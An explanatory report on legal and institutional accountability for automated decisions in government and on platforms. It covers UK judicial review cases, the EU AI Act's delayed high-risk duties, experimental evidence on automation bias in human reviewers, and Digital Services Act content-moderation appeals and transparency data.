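The courts can examine a system already in use if somebody brings a case. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which selects cases for officers to act on. Its filters include nationality, age and another legally protected characteristic, which officials blacked out when they released documents about the tool. A migrant whom officers contact may not know that software prioritised her case, or which of her characteristics caused it to do so.

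### Fifty-five systems and seventy records

By 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had identified at least 55 automated systems that the government had used, according to Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards. For 29 of them the developer was unknown or undisclosed, so a researcher would not know which company, if any, to ask about the training data.

The government keeps its own list of transparency records, which it made compulsory for central departments in February 2024, with exceptions for sensitive information. By May 2025 it had published more than 70, but that figure is now over eighteen months old.

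The official page, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, is longer than the list of 55 systems by at least fifteen entries, but it may not include all 55. It covers tools that assess the risk of reoffending and check advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for fraud. It also covers a mortgage repayment calculator and a chatbot that tells tax officials about their own security policies. A list may therefore be longer because it includes more chatbots, not because officials are more open about decisions. Neither list shows how many systems are in use, and the Dutch register has the same gap.

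Departments publish a record once a tool is live or in a public pilot, which is too late for anyone to question the purchase. The record can still help a claimant's lawyer learn that the tool exists.

### What a judge can review

In *judicial review*, a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was the best one. In England and Wales, a claimant normally has to show that the body exceeded its legal powers, used an unfair procedure or made a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Human rights and equality laws provide further grounds. The claimant needs the court's permission to proceed and must usually apply within three months. If the claimant wins, the judge will often cancel the decision and tell the body to decide again, and the body may lawfully reach the same result.

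The three-month limit for seeking judicial review is workable for someone who disputes the reasons in a refusal letter, but it can run out before an applicant learns that software had any part in the refusal. Judges also work mainly from written evidence, most of which the government holds.

The *duty of candour* is meant to correct that imbalance by requiring a public body to give the court the relevant facts, including those that harm its own case. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards cite a 2002 ruling that central government owes the court "full and accurate explanations of all the facts relevant" to the issue.

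Judges may still accept software without examining how it works. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards found a trend of deference to the government in cases about pandemic measures, where courts could leave technical information unquestioned unless its effects were plainly illogical. English courts have also presumed that a computer works properly unless someone produces evidence that it does not. In the Post Office scandal, which involved criminal trials rather than judicial reviews, courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices, after faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing. A group of sub-postmasters exposed the software's defects in a civil case in 2019, which shows that judges can examine a program closely when they have the evidence.

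### Facial recognition in South Wales

The Court of Appeal came close to that kind of examination in August 2020. South Wales Police had been using cameras in public places to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff who had been near the cameras in December 2017 and March 2018, challenged their use. He lost in the High Court but won his appeal on three grounds.

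The police rules left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. In its data protection assessment, the force had wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe the right to privacy. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as required by the *public sector equality duty*, which obliges public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups.

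The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data because it considered them commercially confidential. The judges thought the refusal might be understandable, but said it did not relieve the police of their own duty. The police lost on this ground because they had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased, although the judges did not find that it was. This reasoning helps claimants, who seldom have the data to prove bias, and it resembles the Dutch ruling against SyRI, in which the judges never saw the risk model.

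The ruling came more than two and a half years after the first scan. The court did not ban facial recognition, and it rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The force later resumed scanning under revised rules.

### The visa tool that no judge examined

That same month the Home Office dropped a visa tool before a court could rule on it. Since 2015 the tool had sorted applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality, and officials checked the red ones more closely. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, brought a judicial review with the help of Foxglove, a group that takes legal action over technology. They argued that the tool discriminated unlawfully and that refusals could raise a nationality's risk rating, leading to more refusals. The Home Office did not accept the allegations, but it agreed to stop using the tool and redesign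 the process.

Use of the tool ended for all future applicants at once, a broader result than many claimants get by winning in court. In Robodebt, by contrast, the Australian department reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to nil but kept averaging other people's income. However, the British case ended without a judgment, so other departments had no ruling to follow, and the court never established how many earlier applicants the tool had harmed.

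### When an official signs the machine's recommendation

Through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Parliament added Article 22C to the UK's data protection law. Since 5 February 2026, the article has given people rights against significant decisions that use their personal data and involve no meaningful human participation. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that people can receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also relaxed an older rule that had prohibited most such decisions unless an exception applied, so people now depend more on these safeguards.

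Article 22C does not apply if an official is meaningfully involved in the decision, even when a machine's recommendation strongly influences the outcome. A caseworker who only glances at a risk score before signing a refusal might not be meaningfully involved. One who reads the whole file would be, but may still not know how often the score is wrong.

Huq argues that judges could fill this gap with a precedent about schools. In the 1970s a newly elected council in Tameside decided to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils. The education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not established whether it could do so without them. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him in 1976. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, said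 that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lawyers call this the *Tameside duty*.

In Huq's view, a public body that relies on an AI recommendation should have to inquire into the system as well as the facts of the case. The body would need to know whether the system suits the purpose and how reliable it is. The more the body relied on the system, the more it would have to find out.

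Suppose that 1% of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and that a tool flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, so the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent is

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

An official who knows this will treat a flag as a reason to look further. An official who has heard only that the tool catches 90% of fraud may treat a flag as near proof and refuse many honest people, even after reading their files.

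The weakness of Huq's proposal is that courts have demanded little under the Tameside duty. The public body mainly decides for itself what to investigate, and a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig, an administrative law scholar whom Huq discusses, questions whether this test is strict enough for AI. Huq replies that the test can adapt, because information about a system's reliability may become so central to a decision that deciding without it is irrational.

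That reply should work against a department that never asked how accurate its tool was, but it would be much weaker against one that relied on the supplier's brochure. The equality duty gave Bridges a stronger argument, but that duty concerns effects on protected groups, while Huq's version of the Tameside duty would also cover errors that affect everyone equally. A claimant would still have to discover that a machine had made a recommendation. She needs some reason to start a case before the duty of candour can help her do so.

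### Thirteen regulators and a missing reply

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded that the existing law was inadequate. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on ten public evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee warned that because so many organisations use AI, and AI works so fast, harms may occur "at a huge scale and very quickly". Its examples included profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee did not measure how often such systems go wrong, but the earlier calculations of volume and delay support its warning.

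The Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law as "patchy and confused". According to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), regulators cannot test a system before release or block it, and the law mostly applies to those who use AI rather than those who design it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI but none specialises in it. A job applicant who suspects that software rejected her because of her race may therefore have to work out whether her complaint is about discrimination, data protection or employment before she knows where to send it.

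Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations from the committee. The committee wants an AI bill that bans some uses, such as inferring people's emotions, and requires approval before anyone can supply or deploy a high-risk system. Both developers and users would have to take care to prevent harm, and organisations would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. A single independent regulator would monitor harms, receive concerns and punish wrongdoing. The committee also said that the mere presence of a human does not count as meaningful involvement. If the law made that clear, Article 22C would cover more of the decisions that officials merely sign.

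A single regulator would give the job applicant one place to complain, but it might not have enough staff to investigate. Existing regulators told the committee in February 2026 that they needed more money and closer cooperation, and that legal powers alone would not be enough.

In July 2024 the government promised to seek legislation on "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". More than two years later it had not introduced a bill, and a bill limited to those models would not have covered a visa-sorting tool. A parliamentary committee can question ministers in public and set them a deadline, but it cannot enforce that deadline. The government's reply to the committee was due on 14 November 2026. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, ten organisations complained to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that no reply had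 appeared.

### Suppliers the state cannot easily leave

Another committee found that the government might struggle to control its suppliers even with better laws. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state*, published in June 2026, describes the public sector's dependence on a few large technology companies, such as Palantir, Microsoft and the Amazon subsidiary AWS. The committee thought the government was "worryingly comfortable" with this, and saw the dependence on overseas suppliers as a weakness that hostile states could exploit.

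A department that cannot easily change supplier has little power to insist on seeing training data or test results. The human rights committee described a related problem, in which large AI developers pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A small public body could then be liable for a fault in a system it could not inspect.

Parliament has trouble tracking even how much the public sector spends on digital technology. The total is more than £26 billion a year, but the science committee found that poor spending data prevented the government from holding those responsible to account. Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State told the committee that nobody maps the spending comprehensively, because earlier attempts took so long that officials did not want to repeat them every year.

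Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards suggest that building systems inside government might cost less and would reduce the problem of trade secrets. They don't prove that it would save money, and the committee also reported that the public sector has too few of the right people for its digital plans. But in-house development would at least let a department answer a judge's questions about its own code.

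### Would assessments and audits work?

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose requiring an assessment of each system against data protection, equality and human rights law, either before a department buys it or while the department is designing it. The government could not use a system that failed. They would also extend the department's duty of candour in court cases to an audit of the algorithm and its data, with technical experts to help the judge understand the findings.

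They do not estimate the cost, but it need not be large relative to existing spending. One thousandth of £26 billion is £26 million, which would pay for 260 assessments a year at a hypothetical £100,000 each. That seems a reasonable price for assessing systems that affect people's liberty or income, but not for assessing mortgage calculators. Court audits are harder to fund. Few benefit claimants could hire an expert to check the government's audit, so the remedy would need public funding to be of much use to them.

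Making assessments compulsory does not ensure that they are done well. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards acknowledge the risk of box-ticking, and the government admitted in 2022 that few organisations complied with an existing rule to consult the data protection regulator before high-risk processing. South Wales Police completed an assessment, but its defects were established only in court. An independent body therefore needs to check assessments and have the power to stop a system from being launched. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards leave open whether this should be a new AI commission, a parliamentary committee or an existing forum of regulators.

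Secrecy is easiest to overcome before a department signs a contract, because it can still refuse to buy. In court, the government may object that disclosure would endanger national security, expose an investigation or help people cheat the system. These can be good reasons to withhold details from the public, but judges can restrict who sees a document and still read it themselves. A bigger obstacle is that even a fully candid department cannot disclose test results that the supplier never shared. An assessor could prevent this by rejecting any contract that does not give the department and a court's experts a right to inspect.

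Assessment would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones. In an emergency like the one in March 2020, the government could reasonably ask to start using a system first and complete the assessment by a fixed date. An assessment can also go out of date when suppliers update their software, so someone would have to repeat it after major changes.

A court may not see an audit of a system until the system has been running for years. Government guidance already recommends periodic reviews of algorithms. A department that followed this guidance could give the judge a recent audit as soon as a claim began. Otherwise, it would have to commission one while its software continued to decide cases.

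## The European Union's AI Act and the human reviewer

Some of the checks that British scholars and MPs have proposed are already law in the European Union. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires developers to test and document AI systems that could do serious harm, and requires organisations that use these systems to appoint people to oversee them. In July 2026 EU legislators postponed most of these duties, which will now apply from December 2027 or later. The Act also relies heavily on human reviewers to notice when a machine is wrong, but in experiments doctors, recruiters and bank staff have often missed such errors.

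### Duties before a system is used

The Act follows the pattern of product-safety law. It calls the developer of a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. Its strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, policing and border control. Annex I covers products that may contain AI, such as medical devices and lifts.

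Software counts as AI under the Act only if it infers its outputs from its inputs, and the preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would probably have covered the Dutch tax authority's risk model, but not Robodebt's averaging, which harmed far more people.

Suppose a company sells a city a model that scores applications for benefits. As the provider, the company would have to manage the model's risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It would then certify its own compliance. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessor, but among the uses in Annex III this requirement currently applies only to biometric systems such as facial recognition, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

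The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists what reviewers should be able to do, including understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* requires the city, as the deployer, to choose reviewers with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Australia's aged care assessors, who could not change a funding result, would have had a strong argument under these rules. But the Act doesn't specify what qualifications a reviewer needs or how long a review should take.

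Before using the model, the city would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. SpringLex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* gives this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. The city would also have to send its results to the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Nobody has to approve the assessment, so the city could use the model after a poor assessment unless the regulator intervened.

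Under the 2026 amendments, the city may reuse parts of its data protection assessment. This avoids repeating work, but it can also carry mistakes into the rights assessment. For instance, if South Wales Police had copied from their flawed data protection assessment, the rights assessment would have been wrong as well.

Providers must also register Annex III systems in an EU database, most of which the public will be able to read. A provider can decide that a system whose use is listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The Commission wanted to stop requiring registration in such cases, but AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that negotiators restored the requirement. They also shortened the form, removing, among other items, the summary of the provider's reasons. A regulator can still ask for the full reasoning, but a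 journalist who looks up the system will not find it. Dutch auditors had already warned that organisations have an incentive to describe their systems as low-risk.

### Regulators, complaints and explanations

The Act gives some powers to bodies that protect rights, such as equality commissions and data protection authorities. *Article 77* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the original and amended versions of the provision. Originally, such a body could demand the documents on an Annex III system and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it must ask that authority for them, and the authority obtains them from the company if necessary. The new power also covers systems outside Annex III, but it is slower to use. An equality commission investigating a hiring tool has to wait for another regulator, which must act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. The commission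 can still use any powers it has under other laws to approach the company directly.

If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a high-risk system has violated someone's rights, the rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. This may prove to be the most useful part of Article 77, because many rights bodies employ lawyers but few data scientists.

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a charity that notices a pattern across many refusals can report it.

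According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, Article 86 gives people the right to have the deployer explain what role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, even if an official signs it. The British rights in Article 22C, by contrast, do not apply once an official is meaningfully involved.

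The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for this right, defends it in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) as a way for people to challenge unfair decisions. An article published by AlgoSoc predicts that the right will have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and data protection law already offers a similar one. People also have to know about a system before they can ask about it, so the Act requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to help make a decision about them, but that duty is among those postponed.

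### The timetable after the "digital omnibus"

Legislators made these changes in the "digital omnibus" on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the new dates.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
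| Powers of market surveillance authorities; Articles 77, 85 and 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for Annex III uses, including Articles 14, 26 and 27 | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Duties for AI in products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Duties for older systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |

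In December 2026 a regulator can punish a banned practice but cannot yet penalise a city for appointing an untrained reviewer. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that enforcement can begin only in countries that have set up their authorities. Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, follow a separate timetable.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since August, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed rules. A bank could plausibly argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027, although data protection law may still entitle the customer to one.

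The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that a provider put on the market before the relevant deadline, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A city that bought the benefits model in November 2027 could use it for almost three years without assessing its effect on rights, and a bank could do the same indefinitely with an unchanged credit-scoring model. Both therefore have a reason to buy early and put off improvements.

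### For and against the delay

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties mainly because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their regulators in time. A provider that follows the standards can show that it complies with the Act. Without them, each company would have had to guess what "effectively overseen" means and might have had to rebuild its system later. The legislators said that simpler compliance would not reduce the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

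According to AI Law Wiki, BEUC said the deal weakened key protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification. If the duties work, delaying them does harm. The hypothetical benefits agency described earlier makes 500 wrong decisions a week, or almost 35,000 over the extra sixteen months, though nobody knows how many of those the new duties would have prevented.

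Late standards are a good reason to postpone the provider's technical duties, but a much weaker reason to postpone the deployer's duties. A city can write down whom its model might harm, and tell applicants that it uses a model, without a European standard. Legislators could have kept those two duties on schedule and postponed the rest.

### Can a reviewer catch the errors?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that laws like this one wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). He also argues that such policies can do harm, because an agency can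 defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supposedly checks it.

People can rely on algorithms too little or too much. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) discusses experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people preferred human forecasts even after an algorithm had proved more accurate. Logg and colleagues found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, though the effect was weaker among experienced forecasters. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore lead them to reject good advice as well as some bad advice.

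Medical experiments show that a wrong suggestion can strongly affect a professional. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
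| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group went wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong.

A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that training may not stop people from following bad AI advice. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and gave them six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% overall, against 85% for the others. The trial was small and the cases were artificial, but the training was probably more than most benefits officers will get. Under the amended Act, organisations must support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

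Some evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, so they could judge the case without relying on the score. A reviewer who sees only the score and a summary has much less information for judging the case.

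Dutch civil servants also did better than Green's conclusion suggests. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested 1,345 of them and found that they did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In an earlier experiment with 904 other people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. The civil servants were not, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them more alert to discrimination. If so, public exposure of a failure can improve later decisions, though it is not known how long the improvement lasts.

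Discrimination is especially hard for a reviewer to catch. Gaudeul and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory system or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender-biased choices, but participants' own biases still affected their decisions. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

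*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) reports an American experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. When the system was severely biased towards candidates of one race, participants chose the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters, but their choices were consistent with the European result.

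These reviewers had a difficult task even if they were trying to be fair. A recruiter who sees one rejected woman cannot tell whether the system rejects too many women. The pattern appears only across hundreds of decisions, which an auditor with access to the records can examine. Replacing a careless reviewer with a careful one may do very little to catch this kind of error.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. The combination tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI and worse where the AI outperformed them. As systems improve, fewer reviewers will be better than the machine they are checking. But a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still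 be worth having if she stops an occasional disastrous mistake.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A reviewer also needs time. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims. Its software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that condition. It passed mismatches to company doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening a patient's file. Laws in many states expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused about 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

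300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours.

At ten minutes per claim, the doctors would have needed 50,000 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 335 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed roughly 150 reviewers.

Cigna replied that the software checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures and helps to pay doctors faster. It said the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that it explains how to resubmit a claim or appeal. This is a reasonable defence of automating the check, since ten minutes of a doctor's time may add nothing when a code is plainly wrong. But it is a poor defence of the doctor's signature, which implies a medical judgement that nobody can make in 1.2 seconds. Patients could still be billed when Cigna refused their claims, and in one document it had estimated that only 5% of them would appeal, so waiting for complaints would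 have revealed few of its mistakes.

Cigna could have learned far more with less work by reviewing a random sample of the refusals. A sample of 385, the size used in the earlier examples, would take about 64 hours at ten minutes per refusal, less than the doctors spent on the 300,000. This would not correct every wrong refusal, but it would show whether the software was good enough to run without a doctor and which kinds of claim needed one.

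### Laux's institutional distrust

Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, accepts much of the evidence against human reviewers but still wants to keep human control. He proposes building institutions that assume the overseers will sometimes fail. Democracies already treat politicians this way by holding regular elections and letting courts review decisions, and Laux thinks citizens have better reason to trust a government under such checks.

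He distinguishes people who can affect a decision before it takes effect, such as a doctor using a diagnostic tool, from those who review it afterwards, such as an auditor or an appeal body. Either group may lack the necessary skill or have the wrong incentives. The radiologists in the experiment had too little skill to resist a bad suggestion. An auditor who hopes for another contract may know what is wrong but not report it.

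Laux proposes six principles, starting with justification. Like Green, he wants evidence that overseers can do the job before anyone relies on them. Green would have public agencies justify each system and its human oversight in a written report, and run experiments if no evidence exists. An agency could, for example, slip 100 cases with known errors into its reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. Laux warns that such tests work better for safety than for fairness, because people disagree about what a fair decision is. Many errors in benefit decisions are factual, however, such as an out-of-date address.

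Another principle is to have several people make a decision. The Act already does this for biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration and border control. Suppose each reviewer misses 80% of the machine's mistakes, as the inexperienced radiologists did. If their errors are independent, both will miss

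0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

At the experienced radiologists' miss rate of about 55%, both reviewers would miss only 30%. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice because both see the same misleading suggestion. Laux thinks that two people are almost always too few for a group to judge better than its members, and that a third should join if the aim is better judgement.

He would also rotate auditors so that they don't become dependent on the companies they inspect. Because each new auditor has to learn how a system works, he suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Several bodies should have enough technical skill to check one another, so that no single overseer becomes too powerful. People harmed by bad oversight should be able to appeal or sue, and the public should be able to see how well reviewers perform. A company that relies on AI to do the reviewing should have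 to disclose this.

Laux's article argues for a design but doesn't test it. He acknowledges that the effects on competence are uncertain, and he cites no trial in which rotating the auditors of an AI system or enlarging a review panel reduced wrong decisions. His proposals also cost money, and an agency that automated to save on staff will be reluctant to hire a third reviewer. Still, his approach fits the experimental evidence better than a rule that merely requires a human reviewer. An auditor can find the discrimination that the recruiters missed, and testing reviewers with known errors would have exposed a 1.2-second review within a day.

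The Act requires little of this. Writing about the draft, Laux thought it would go too far to read it as requiring tests of whether human oversight works. He suggested that the technical standards should require providers and deployers to disclose how well their reviewers perform. Those standards were unfinished when legislators postponed the high-risk duties, so the standards' drafters still have time to include such a requirement.

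## Content moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act

Most of the AI Act's duties do not apply yet, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest internet platforms since August 2023. It governs *content moderation*, the decisions by which a platform removes a post, limits who sees it or suspends an account. Private companies make these decisions, often with no person involved, and report about 21 million of them a day, whereas Robodebt involved little more than a million reviews in total. No public body could examine that many decisions individually, so the DSA requires companies to explain and reconsider their own decisions and gives outsiders several ways to check on them.

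### From a deleted photograph to a fine

In December 2025 a Czech photographer of artistic nudes challenged Facebook's removal of a picture. The nipples in it were blurred, as Facebook's owner, Meta, requires.

Under the Act, a platform has to send the user a *statement of reasons* saying what it did, which law or platform rule it applied and whether it used software. The user can then appeal free of charge to the platform, which may not decide the appeal using software alone. Anyone still unhappy can go to court or, more cheaply, to an *out-of-court dispute body*, which a national regulator certifies and the platforms pay for. The photographer went to one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the Centre looked at the picture, disagreed with Meta and recommended restoring it for adults only, which Meta did in March 2026.

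These measures help individual users. Platforms also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive, so that outsiders can examine moderation decisions across many users.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Every year they must assess the *systemic risks* of their services, such as the spread of illegal material or damage to elections, and pay an independent firm to audit their compliance. They must also give qualified researchers access to data. The Commission supervises these platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their global revenue (RPC, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA*, 2026).

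### Seventy-three seconds of decisions

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days. The platforms classed 43% of the moderation decisions as fully automated.

Shopping sites account for much of the total. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to Maynard's private analysis of the data, *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*. The eight largest social media platforms submitted 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, or about 40 a second.

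Most corrections happen inside the companies, without any outside body looking at the post. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Maynard's later *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* puts the rate at 39% for the second half of 2025, including partial reversals, but it relies on the companies' own figures, and a few companies dominate the data. As with the aged care reviews, neither percentage is an error rate for all decisions.

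Far fewer disputes leave the building.

| | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of reasons, all platforms | 3.8 billion | 180 days to early September 2026 |
| Statements from eight social media platforms | 630 million | July to December 2025 |
| Appeals to the platforms themselves | 165 million | about two years |
| Disputes sent to Appeals Centre Europe | over 24,000 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
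| Disputes it decided after seeing the content | 2,907 | April 2025 to March 2026 |

The eight platforms make 2,907 decisions in about 73 seconds. The Appeals Centre needed a year, and took 65 days over an average dispute.

It is one of nine such bodies, and some of its disputes concern posts that a platform left up, which produce no statement of reasons. But the gap between disputes and decisions is too wide for this to matter much. If all nine bodies together took 50,000 disputes a year about removals and suspensions, that would still be about one for every 25,000 decisions by the eight platforms. Many of the other decisions, such as spam removals, didn't deserve a hearing, but an outsider can't tell from the number of disputes which ones did.

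### Losing by default

In 72% of its decisions, the Appeals Centre found for the user without seeing the content, because the platform had not sent it within 30 days. The problem was worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible users asked the Centre to review a suspension, but it received the relevant content and made a decision in fewer than 150 of those cases. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post that had led to the suspension.

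A default decision doesn't bind the platform, which must only engage with the process "in good faith". The Centre gets no consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions. Another dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, does ask whether its decisions are carried out. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues), written by User Rights staff and a consultancy, reports that TikTok handled the content as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms in about 13%.

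User Rights has an interest in showing that platforms should listen to it, but that interest is unlikely to explain the difference between two companies dealing with the same body. Meta's position resembles that of the Australian welfare department, which lost at the tribunal and kept averaging incomes to calculate debts. Meta is under even less pressure, because the department had to cancel the debt in each case it lost, whereas Meta doesn't have to comply with User Rights' decisions.

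When the Appeals Centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. This isn't an overall error rate, but the breakdown can help platforms find weak spots to work on first. The Centre disagreed in 70% of disputes about reported hate speech that a platform had left up, and in 65% of disputes about posts removed under rules on restricted goods.

### What the database leaves out

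The public database covers everyone and doesn't depend on complaints, but it doesn't fully make up for the small number of disputes because its entries describe decisions without including the posts. Even with a perfect random sample of entries, an inspector couldn't tell how many of the decisions were wrong. Researchers can check whether the entries are complete and agree with what the companies report elsewhere.

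In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) did this for all 630 million entries from the eight platforms in the second half of 2025. Platforms also publish periodic reports with totals, which for that half-year had to follow the Commission's standard template for the first time. The entries and the reports should give the same number of measures that a platform took on its own initiative under its own rules.

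| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

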